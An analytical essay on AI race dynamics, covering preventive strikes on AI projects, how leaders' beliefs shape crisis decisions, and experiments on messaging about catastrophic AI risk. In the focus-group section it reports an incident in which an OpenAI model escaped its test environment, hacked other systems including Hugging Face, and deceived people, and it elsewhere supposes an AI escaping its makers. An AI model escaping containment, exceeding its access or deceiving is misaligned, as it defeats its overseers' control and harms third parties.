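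Mistakes could lead to the same result. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a country can count its rival's missiles but not its AI capabilities, so both sides may enter a war expecting to win. A government might also fear that its rival will soon use AI to find its submarines and mobile launchers or to build a missile defence without gaps, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that such methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues think the fear could make governments quick to attack in a crisis even if Fearon is right.

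Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and later perhaps with strikes on data centres. Because sabotage is fairly easy, every state expects such an attempt to fail and so has less reason to make one. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

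Under MAIM, states threaten to respond to research rather than to an attack that everyone can see, as in nuclear deterrence. Governments would therefore have to agree on which projects are intolerable and recognise them in time, and both are seriously complicated by the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities. A state may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to great powers threatening each other with preventive war.

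### Why it might not

According to Patell and Guest, an adversary has a reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States wants to use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If a foreign government gives the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance if the ones before it hold, it would put the danger at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, before considering whether a strike would work. Patell and Guest therefore think that partial reassurance about American intentions could be enough to make war look like the worse gamble.

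They also advise against relying too heavily on public promises, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. None of the vignettes involved a promise, so they provide no evidence on this point.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that would make leaders more or less likely to attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, much depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI, so briefing them on how much AI could change the world might help them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

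In an abstract reposted under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, RAND researchers suggest that uncertainty about what AGI will do could either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Ordinary people might be divided in the same way, but the AI vignette could not test this because it removed most of the uncertainty.

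A government that fears a rival's AI can also prepare to survive it. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy calls for making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In the earlier formula, this lowers the harm a rival's breakthrough could do, and therefore the benefit of a strike. Neither AI vignette included a similar option.

### What the CNAS report proposed

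In September 2026, news outlets reported that an American think tank wanted to bomb Chinese data centres, which made its proposal sound more definite than it was. Data centres were plausible military targets, since Iran had bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Stokes, a national security staffer under President Obama, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost. He also thinks AGI might arrive gradually, with no moment of arrival that an outsider could observe, so a preventive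 strike would have no obvious deadline.

None of his nine main recommendations is to attack China. The closest is to hold an exercise exploring "when and how" Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to create diplomatic channels with China about AI, track progress towards AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

The Developpez.com article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* quotes the former official as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He nevertheless urges the government to plan for extreme measures, including preventive bombing and cyberattacks. At an event after his analysis was published, he said agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. William Hartung,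 an arms analyst, responded that striking data centres because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

Wilkins (2026) fairly kept the word "consider" in the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, misdescribed planning as a proposal. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) did the same in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). The headline means that a US think tank has proposed attacking Chinese data centres, which it calls "extreme recklessness", although the article's own summary describes the report as openly *discussing* such strikes.

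Stokes is asking for preparation, not war. But his exercise would examine "when and how" to intervene, and a Chinese official could reasonably infer that Washington had already decided to intervene. An official who saw only Guancha's headline would have even more reason for alarm. If Rendall and colleagues are right about first-strike fears, a mistaken belief that the United States is preparing to attack could make a crisis more dangerous.

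## How leaders' dispositions shape decisions under uncertainty

A Chinese official who read Guancha's headline might conclude that Washington was preparing for war, and a colleague might dismiss it as think-tank talk. Few citizens ever have to act on such a judgement, but a head of government may have to within hours. Political scientists have therefore studied whether leaders' beliefs and personalities change what they do in a crisis.

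### Why leaders matter most when evidence is thin

Suppose a deadly AI project is twice as likely as a harmless one to stop publishing its research, and spies report that a foreign project has stopped. Before the report, one president put the chance that the project was deadly at 5 percent, and another put it at 40 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, each should double the odds, which raises the first president's estimate to about 10 percent and the second's to about 57 percent.

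| President's estimate before the report | After this ambiguous report | After a report 200 times as likely if the project is deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 91% |
| 40% | 57% | 99% |

If both presidents would act once they put the danger above 30 percent, one waits and the other acts after the ambiguous report, although both have reasoned correctly. After the stronger report, both act. Temperament also affects where a leader sets the threshold. Someone who dreads being caught unprepared may act at 10 percent, while someone who dreads starting a needless war may wait until 80 percent.

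### Beliefs about the adversary

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied how such prior beliefs affect decisions about attacking nuclear programmes. According to a common theory of how rising powers cause wars, any government should at least consider force when a rival is about to get the bomb. In an article discussed by Volpe (2018) in *Article Review 91*, Whitlark lists five American presidents who did not consider it, including Harry Truman with the Soviet Union and Jimmy Carter with Pakistan.

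Whitlark argues that whether leaders consider force to stop an adversary from getting nuclear weapons depends on beliefs they bring into office. Pessimists think each new nuclear state makes accidents, wars and further proliferation more likely, while optimists think the horror of nuclear war makes everyone cautious. In her theory, leaders leave force unconsidered only if they are optimists who also think they can deter the particular adversary. She uses archives to trace what leaders believed before the decision. She counts leaders as considering force if they involve part of the national security apparatus and ask whether an attack is feasible.

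Her main evidence is a comparison of John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who confronted the same Chinese nuclear programme. Kennedy had worried about the spread of nuclear weapons for years and doubted that anyone could deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong, so he explored a range of military options. Johnson, who succeeded him in November 1963, had less developed views on foreign affairs and more faith in deterrence. Whitlark argues that Johnson did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack. He abandoned the military options as China prepared for its first nuclear test in October 1964.

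The two presidents did not have identical evidence, however. Kennedy probably never saw a 1963 study by Robert Johnson, a State Department official, that played down the threat. Lyndon Johnson also had less time before the test, and Volpe suggests that he may have considered an attack and decided it was too late. Kennedy had already ordered studies of how to forestall the Chinese programme, and Johnson received them soon after taking office. That he ordered none of his own is therefore weak evidence that he never considered force. After the test, a committee of outside advisers he appointed listed destroying China's nuclear capability as an option. Whitlark does not count this as considering force because the advisers were not government officials.

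The comparison is fairly good evidence that Kennedy was more interested in military options than Johnson was. It is weaker evidence about why, and since neither president attacked, it cannot show that pessimists go to war more often. China has not used a nuclear weapon since, but this does not prove that Johnson judged the risk correctly, because a leader who takes a one-in-ten risk will usually avoid the bad outcome.

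Volpe also doubts that there have been enough optimists to explain why preventive strikes are so rare. Since the Cold War, almost every senior American security official has been a pessimist. Two of the most pessimistic, Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, served under President George H. W. Bush when North Korea was starting its nuclear programme. Yet senior officials in that administration insisted on ruling out force, because even discussing it might spoil their diplomacy. Leaders can evidently believe a danger is grave and still think force would make it worse.

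### Treating a one percent chance as a certainty

Cheney is better known for a much more aggressive rule. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a meeting in November 2001 about reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Cheney, by then vice president, said that if there was a one percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

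Treating an unlikely attack as certain can greatly change a decision. Suppose the bomb would kill 500,000 people. If the chance of an attack is one percent, a measure that removes the danger completely saves 5,000 lives in expectation. A leader who treats the attack as certain will expect the same measure to save 500,000. He could then approve a war that kills 100,000 people, 20 times as many as it would save in expectation. This error multiplies Δ*p* by 100 in the formula for overreaction.

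The rule changes the decision only for measures that would do between one and 100 percent as much harm as the catastrophe. Questioning the scientists and searching their offices do so little harm that they would be sensible whether the chance of catastrophe was one percent or 100 percent. When the catastrophe is human extinction, the range of affected measures includes some that would kill billions of people.

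Better intelligence is also of little use to anyone who follows the rule, because they would respond to a 2 percent chance and a 90 percent chance in the same way. A government that received 100 unrelated warnings, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, would treat them all as certain and, on average, be wrong about 99 of them.

A leader also cannot apply the rule consistently. Attacking Pakistan, which already had nuclear weapons, would surely have carried at least a one percent chance of nuclear war. If Cheney had treated that chance as a certainty too, the rule would have forbidden the attack. A leader therefore has to choose which small chances to treat as certain, and his prior beliefs will influence the choice. The rule is a deliberate policy, unlike the probability neglect Sunstein describes, so even a calm leader could follow it.

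### Concern for reputation

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied a personality trait called self-monitoring. High self-monitors pay attention to how others see them and adjust their behaviour to make a good impression, while low self-monitors prefer to act the same way with everyone. Yarhi-Milo expected high self-monitoring presidents to be more willing to fight in order to look resolute.

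Most of the presidents she studied were dead, so she asked 68 historians to fill in the standard personality questionnaire on behalf of presidents they had studied (Haslam, 2019, *Fighting for face*). She told them to think of each man as he was before his first election and avoided hinting that she was interested in war. The historians rated Kennedy, Johnson, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton as high self-monitors, and Gerald Ford, Carter and George H. W. Bush as low ones.

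In *Roundtable XI-10* (Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Yarhi-Milo's book, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz reports that high self-monitors started nearly twice as many militarised disputes as low self-monitors. These are disputes in which states threaten, display or use military force. The difference remained after Yarhi-Milo accounted for various domestic and international conditions. According to Haslam, disputes under high self-monitors were also more likely to end well for the United States.

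Self-monitoring should matter most for doves, who doubt that force works but may use it to protect their image. Clinton, a dove and a high self-monitor, kept troops in Somalia partly out of concern for America's reputation. Carter, a dove and a low self-monitor, routinely ignored his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who often urged him to show toughness.

This evidence is suggestive, but only seven presidents were clearly high or low in self-monitoring. Even if all four high self-monitors had started more disputes than all three low ones, that ordering would occur by chance one time in 35. The historians also knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have affected their ratings despite the instructions.

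Kennedy and Johnson were both high self-monitors, so the trait cannot explain why they approached China's bomb differently. Other research would have suggested that Johnson, a Texan, was more likely to attack, because conflicts under Southern presidents have been twice as likely to involve force. Schultz makes a similar complaint about Vietnam, where scholars could attribute Johnson's escalation to his Southern background, his beliefs about foreign aggression, his limited combat experience or his self-monitoring. Until scholars can say which trait matters most in which circumstances, they can predict few decisions, even if they can explain almost any decision afterwards.

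### Military service and rebellion

Leaders' biographies are easier to measure than their personalities. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, examined more than 2,500 heads of state in office between 1875 and 2004. Those who had served in the military without seeing combat were more likely to start disputes and wars than those who had fought. Their examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush. They suggest that such leaders are comfortable with military force but have not learned its dangers firsthand.

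Combat veterans were not especially likely to start conflicts, except in very autocratic countries or where civilians had weak control over the armed forces. Former rebels were even more likely to start disputes than leaders who had served without fighting. Rebellions usually fail, and the losers may be killed, so people who join one tend to accept high risks. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), in *The Experiences That Matter I*, found no relationship between leaders' education and conflict.

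Countries with dangerous neighbours may choose soldiers as leaders and also fight more often. Horowitz and Stam tried to account for this, partly by looking at leaders whose rise to power was closest to random. Their large sample makes their findings about average behaviour more trustworthy than those from Yarhi-Milo's comparison of presidents, but still a poor guide to any one decision. George W. Bush, for example, invaded Iraq, yet Whitlark lists him as not considering force against Syria's nuclear programme. Most of the disputes in Horowitz and Stam's data also had much lower stakes than national survival.

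### Hawkishness and the feeling of power

A hawk generally believes that military force works. Yarhi-Milo measured this belief by analysing presidents' foreign policy speeches, and found that Truman, Eisenhower and Ford were hawkish while Kennedy, Carter and George H. W. Bush were not. Kennedy nevertheless explored attacking China, which suggests that a leader's beliefs about a particular enemy can outweigh a general distrust of force.

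Hawkishness may also change with a country's fortunes. In five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, people who felt that their state was stronger than its rivals were more hawkish. Their sense of national power mattered more than their personality or moral values, and it made even some doves hawkish. An experiment on Americans supported the view that feeling powerful makes people hawkish, rather than the reverse. The feeling of power accounted for about 64 percent of the experiment's effect on hawkishness, while hawkishness accounted for about 6 percent of its effect on the feeling of power. These percentages rest on strong assumptions about cause and effect, and the participants were ordinary citizens, not leaders.

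If holding an advantage makes leaders more aggressive, a lead in AI could have that effect. In theories of preventive war, the likely aggressor is instead a country that fears losing ground. A government that is ahead today but expects a rival to overtake it has both reasons to attack, so it may be the most dangerous.

### Tolerance of uncertainty

A leader who tolerates uncertainty can gather more evidence while waiting is still safe. One who finds doubt unbearable may settle on an answer too soon, whether by ordering a strike or by dismissing a warning, so intolerance of uncertainty does not clearly favour either choice.

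Evidence on overconfidence in leaders is mostly indirect. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, an essay on nuclear deterrence, reviews research suggesting that uncertainty often leads to overconfidence. In simulated war games, more overconfident players were more likely to attack because they expected to win. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they soon learn whether they were right, but leaders have no similar way to practise deciding whether to attack an AI project.

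The essay is most pessimistic about autocrats who hold power personally. They have learned from success to trust their instincts, and they surround themselves with loyalists who are afraid to correct them. The proposed remedy is to make decision-makers consider other explanations and state why they might be wrong. This is sensible and takes little effort, but an autocrat whose advisers fear him is unlikely to hear an honest answer.

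### Whether leaders respond as the public does

Few presidents take part in experiments, so researchers often study the public and hope that leaders think similarly. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard University, tested this by collecting experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared the effects of 162 treatments, such as a change in the wording of a scenario, on the two groups. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that only 19 effects, or 12 percent, differed significantly.

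Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic result but found a serious limitation. Most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group, and if a treatment affects neither group, the two will seem to respond alike.

| Treatments compared | Number | Share in which elites and the public differed |
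|---|---|---|
| All those in Kertzer's analysis | 162 | 12% |
| Relevant political ones, with similar ones combined | 90 | 23% |
| Those that clearly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Those that clearly affected elites | 30 | 63% |

The last two figures may be too high. Selecting treatments that had a significant effect on one group favours cases where chance exaggerated that effect, and therefore the gap between the groups. The 12 percent is probably too low, since many elite samples were too small to reveal a difference. The similarity between elites and the public is therefore much less certain than Kertzer's headline figure implies.

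Kertzer also compared opinions on foreign policy in surveys of 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public. The correlation between the groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 once he adjusted for demographic differences. This suggests that elites often disagree with the public because of demographic traits such as education or income rather than expertise. But a high correlation means only that the policies most popular with one group tend to be the most popular with the other, so elites could still be more willing to use force on every question.

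Elites do not seem to be more protective of democratic rules than the public. Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. People who saw their opponents as especially threatening were among the most willing.

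The public is still not a good stand-in for a president, because a head of government receives secret briefings, bears responsibility for the result and has survived a long contest for power. In the 2026 study, large numbers of Americans chose a nuclear strike on Iran. That is a reason to worry about the people who might advise a president, but it is not an estimate of what a president would do.

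### What officials think the public wants

Public opinion can still affect a crisis if officials pay attention to it. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites three survey experiments. In one, seeing public opinion data changed senior politicians' views on international issues. In another, public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. The third found that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support the use of nuclear weapons. Public fear could therefore make a strike more likely even if officials are calm, and public opposition could restrain officials who favour one.

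Officials respond to what they think the public wants, and they may be wrong about it. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite and 13,687 other Americans between 2004 and 2024. The elites, who included officials, academics and journalists, systematically thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They mainly relied on a stereotype of inward-looking voters instead of assuming that the public agreed with them.

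A paired experiment showed that elites also underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. In an AI crisis, this kind of mistake could lead a president to underestimate how much voters would care about international approval or support joint action with other countries. However, the surveys did not ask about AI. Correcting the mistake would also not necessarily make war less likely, because voters who favour an active foreign policy may also favour force.

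### Public fear and the choice of leader

Voters also influence decisions by choosing who makes them. Some psychologists think humans evolved to prefer dominant leaders during conflicts between groups, because a forceful person can intimidate enemies and stop group members from shirking. A frightened public might then elect someone more willing to use force, even if its fear has no direct effect on the leader in office.

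In *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders*, Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues randomly assigned 5,008 people in 25 countries to imagine that their country was at war, that it was at peace, or simply that they were about to elect a new leader. Participants then chose a leader from each of ten pairs of faces. Both faces in a pair showed the same person, but the researchers had digitally altered one to look more dominant and the other less so. The results broadly supported the idea that conflict increases the preference for dominant leaders. People who saw society as more dangerous or full of conflict also had a stronger preference for dominant leaders.

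Many of the samples were students or other easily recruited people, so the study is better evidence that the pattern is widespread than of how strong it is in any country. The choice was also artificial. For the war question, participants chose who should lead the country "safely through the war" from faces that differed in little but dominance, while real candidates also differ in competence, honesty and party.

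*What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?* (Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,081 Ukrainians at the start of Russia's invasion in 2022, 811 of whom were interviewed again later. The war made dominance more attractive and competence and warmth less attractive, but Ukrainians still valued both more than dominance. People who reacted to the war with aggressive emotions placed more value on all the leadership traits, while fear made little difference. This fits Huddy's finding that perceived threat and anxiety have different effects, and it counts against the idea that frightened people want a strongman.

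People can want a dominant leader without wanting to break normal rules, because dominant leaders can obey the law. An experiment on 2,611 Americans in December 2023 tested the link between these preferences. Participants read about Thomas Johnson, a fictional presidential candidate from their own party, who either issued executive orders to get around Congress and restricted critical media, or was willing to work with Congress and respected critical media. Researchers then told some participants that conflict with Russia or China was escalating and others that there was peace.

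Participants saw the undemocratic candidate as more aggressive and intimidating, and in peacetime they strongly preferred the democratic one. The threat of conflict weakened this preference but did not reverse it. Republicans shifted the most and no longer preferred the democratic candidate. Independents came to see the two candidates as equally capable of handling the conflict but still preferred to vote for the democratic one, while Democrats shifted less.

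This is more worrying than a preference for tough-looking faces, because the candidate had violated democratic principles. In a general election, the effect could matter even if most voters prefer a candidate who respects those principles, since many would have to vote against their own party to reject one who does not. The experiment did not test that choice. It also measured support only once, immediately after people read about the conflict, so the effect might fade before election day.

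### Leaders in an AI crisis

All this research concerns wars, nuclear programmes or conventional disputes, so applying it to AI requires inference. The safest inference is that leaders' prior beliefs will matter a great deal, because a rival's AI capabilities are harder to observe than its missiles. Those beliefs are harder to predict. Presidents of the 1960s could draw on nearly two decades of argument about nuclear weapons, whereas many current leaders took office before they had any reason to form a settled view of superintelligence. Their advisers may therefore have unusual influence, although Carter and Reagan mostly listened to advisers who already shared their inclinations.

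The kind of threat also matters. Whitlark's optimists could tolerate a hostile nuclear state because they expected to deter its leaders from using the bomb. A leader who feared that China would use AI to dominate other countries might reason similarly. But if he feared that the AI would escape its makers and kill everyone, deterring China's leaders would be of little use once they had lost control of it. He might then consider a strike even if he had been optimistic about nuclear deterrence, though he might just warn Beijing.

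The studies of dominant leaders all involve a human enemy, so they do not show whether fear of AI itself would make voters want a dominant leader. The Ukrainian results suggest that fear alone may not. But if voters blame a rival country for the danger, the crisis would be much more like the conflicts in these experiments.

Researchers could test some of these inferences with former officials. They would first ask each official how likely a deadly AI project is and whether the rival can be deterred, then randomly provide weak or strong evidence about a project and ask what to do. If prior beliefs matter as the arithmetic implies, those beliefs should predict the officials' choices much better when the evidence is weak.

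## Tests of messages about catastrophic AI risk

Campaigners, scientists and AI companies warn the public that AI could kill or disempower people everywhere, and researchers have begun to test how people respond. Most tests measure whether a warning makes people more worried or more supportive of regulation, but hardly any measure whether it makes them accept bans, emergency powers or force.

### Four responses to a warning

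People who read that AI could cause human extinction may worry more, either because they now think the danger is more likely or because they feel anxious. They may want the government to prioritize it over other problems. They may support ordinary regulation, such as safety tests, or accept an extraordinary measure, such as a ban on advanced AI or detention without charge.

People can have any one of these responses without the others. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about several of them in April 2023. It estimated that 28 percent of the public worried at least a fair amount about AI in daily life, and that 22 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Yet 51 percent supported a pause on some AI research, and 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration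 regulates medicines.

People who worried more, or thought extinction more likely, were more likely to support the pause. They also tended to favour regulation, but this link was not robust. Perhaps many people wanted regulation because of fraud or job losses, while a pause appealed mainly to those who saw a serious danger. These correlations do not show how a warning would affect support for either policy.

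Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines responses to a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. A warning could make these people more worried about AI without making them rank it above climate change.

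### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

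Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ more in content than in tone.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale also used in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So a few alarming headlines can slightly change what people think AI *could* do, but a person might accept that AI could cause extinction and still think it very unlikely.

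The experiments showed no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing, and the estimate in the larger third experiment was slightly positive. The correction matters because the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

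The experiments are less convincing about distraction in politics, because respondents can give both kinds of danger the highest rating, while legislatures and newspapers have to divide limited time and space between them. A better test would make people divide money or attention between the two, as Coleman and colleagues did with extinction and current issues. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition and about AI policies, but their article reports effects only on beliefs about AI's risks.

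People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. A warning about extinction could therefore still change people's minds, but they would start out more sceptical of it than of a warning about immediate harms.

### Articles for and against AI

Longer texts can have larger effects. In a preregistered survey experiment in May 2024, 829 Americans read a mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 read one about its risks. Both articles were about 400 words long and covered the same topics, including jobs, health care and education. A control group of 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. All answers were on seven-point scales.

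| Opinion | Effect of the favourable article | Effect of the critical article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |
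| Science can overcome almost any problem | No significant change | −0.22 |

The critical article changed what people expected from AI almost four times as much as it changed their support for regulation. Many people may already have wanted regulation, which would leave less room for an increase. The result also fits the climate experiments, in which worse news often had little effect on support for ordinary policies.

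The statement about understanding all future problems comes closest to a pause. Taken literally, it would block almost every new AI product, because nobody can foresee every problem. Most people probably read it as a call for caution, so the increase of 0.31 points is weak evidence of support for a drastic measure.

The critical article combined several worries, including medical errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a warning about extinction. The results may also have been affected because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. If the groups were originally equal in size, this rule removed about a third of the people assigned to read an article. Those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI than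 the control group.

In an earlier paper, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) told some Americans in one sentence that, according to some people, AI could "spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who read no argument and 59 percent of those who read a favourable sentence. Some participants also saw pictures, including frightening AIs from films. The researchers also asked about banning AI, which few others have done. But they ran the experiment before ChatGPT existed, when most people had little experience of AI, and one sentence gives readers no reason to believe such an extraordinary claim.

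In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people less supportive of regulation, but the favourable article in the 2024 experiment did not. That article covered many topics, so readers may have welcomed AI's benefits while still wanting rules for its other effects.

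In a small pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Fifty-two percent said it had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent said the same about their support for federal regulation. Asking people whether a text changed their minds encourages them to say yes, so these figures are very weak evidence of persuasion, even though they look far more impressive than the randomised results.

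### Why extinction ranked below jobs and children

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation want more public pressure for AI regulation, and doubt that warnings of extinction will create it. Their 2025 paper with colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The team surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025.

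In each of 15 questions, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message's net score is how often people chose it as the best minus how often they chose it as the worst. For example, if 100 people see a message, 40 choose it as the best and 10 as the worst, it scores +30.

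Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these from other fields and did not test them.

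The first explanation is doubtful. It relies on terror management theory, whose main predictions have failed in large replications. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did not rank last. The third is more plausible, because people can easily picture a child in trouble or the loss of a job. Another possible explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely, as the answers to Hoes and Gilardi's surveys suggest, and so have no need to avoid thinking about it.

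The test shows which messages people prefer, but not how persuasive any of them is. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must come last even if all 18 messages would move people to act. The test had no comparison group that read no messages, so the researchers could not measure whether messages about extinction changed anyone's views. Hoes and Gilardi could measure this, and they found that such messages had some effect. Their finding counts against a suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction.

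People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with political action, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that ranked first in the survey might therefore produce fewer petitions than its score implies.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular line, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, considerably lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. The low score for existential risk could partly reflect the wording of its three messages, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

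They also looked at Google searches from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after leading scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The rise suggests that a concrete tragedy can direct attention to regulation, but one news story is not a controlled comparison, and search data don't show which rules people want.

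### Moving from present harms to catastrophe

Campaigners can combine themes in one message. Engagious, an opinion research firm, tested scripts that started with familiar problems and ended with catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious does not name a sponsor.

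The script it recommends has four steps:

1. Current problems, including job losses, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The victims included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
3. Possible catastrophes, including people using AI to cause mass harm or gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humanity.
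4. Specific government measures, such as testing by the Department of Energy, incident reports, export controls on chips and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm concluded that participants now saw the danger as real after dismissing it as fearmongering.

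The incident reminded focus group participants of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. A survey with fixed answers could easily miss such objections.

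Focus groups cannot show how many people in the country share a view, because they are small and participants influence one another. For example, one confident speaker can make the others hide their doubts. Engagious also reports no group sizes or scores, so readers cannot tell how large its "sizable persuasive effect" was.

Comparing the two rounds cannot show that the incident caused the change. The second script also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. News about AI changed between the rounds too. To test the recommended order, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to hear the same material in a different order, or without the incident.

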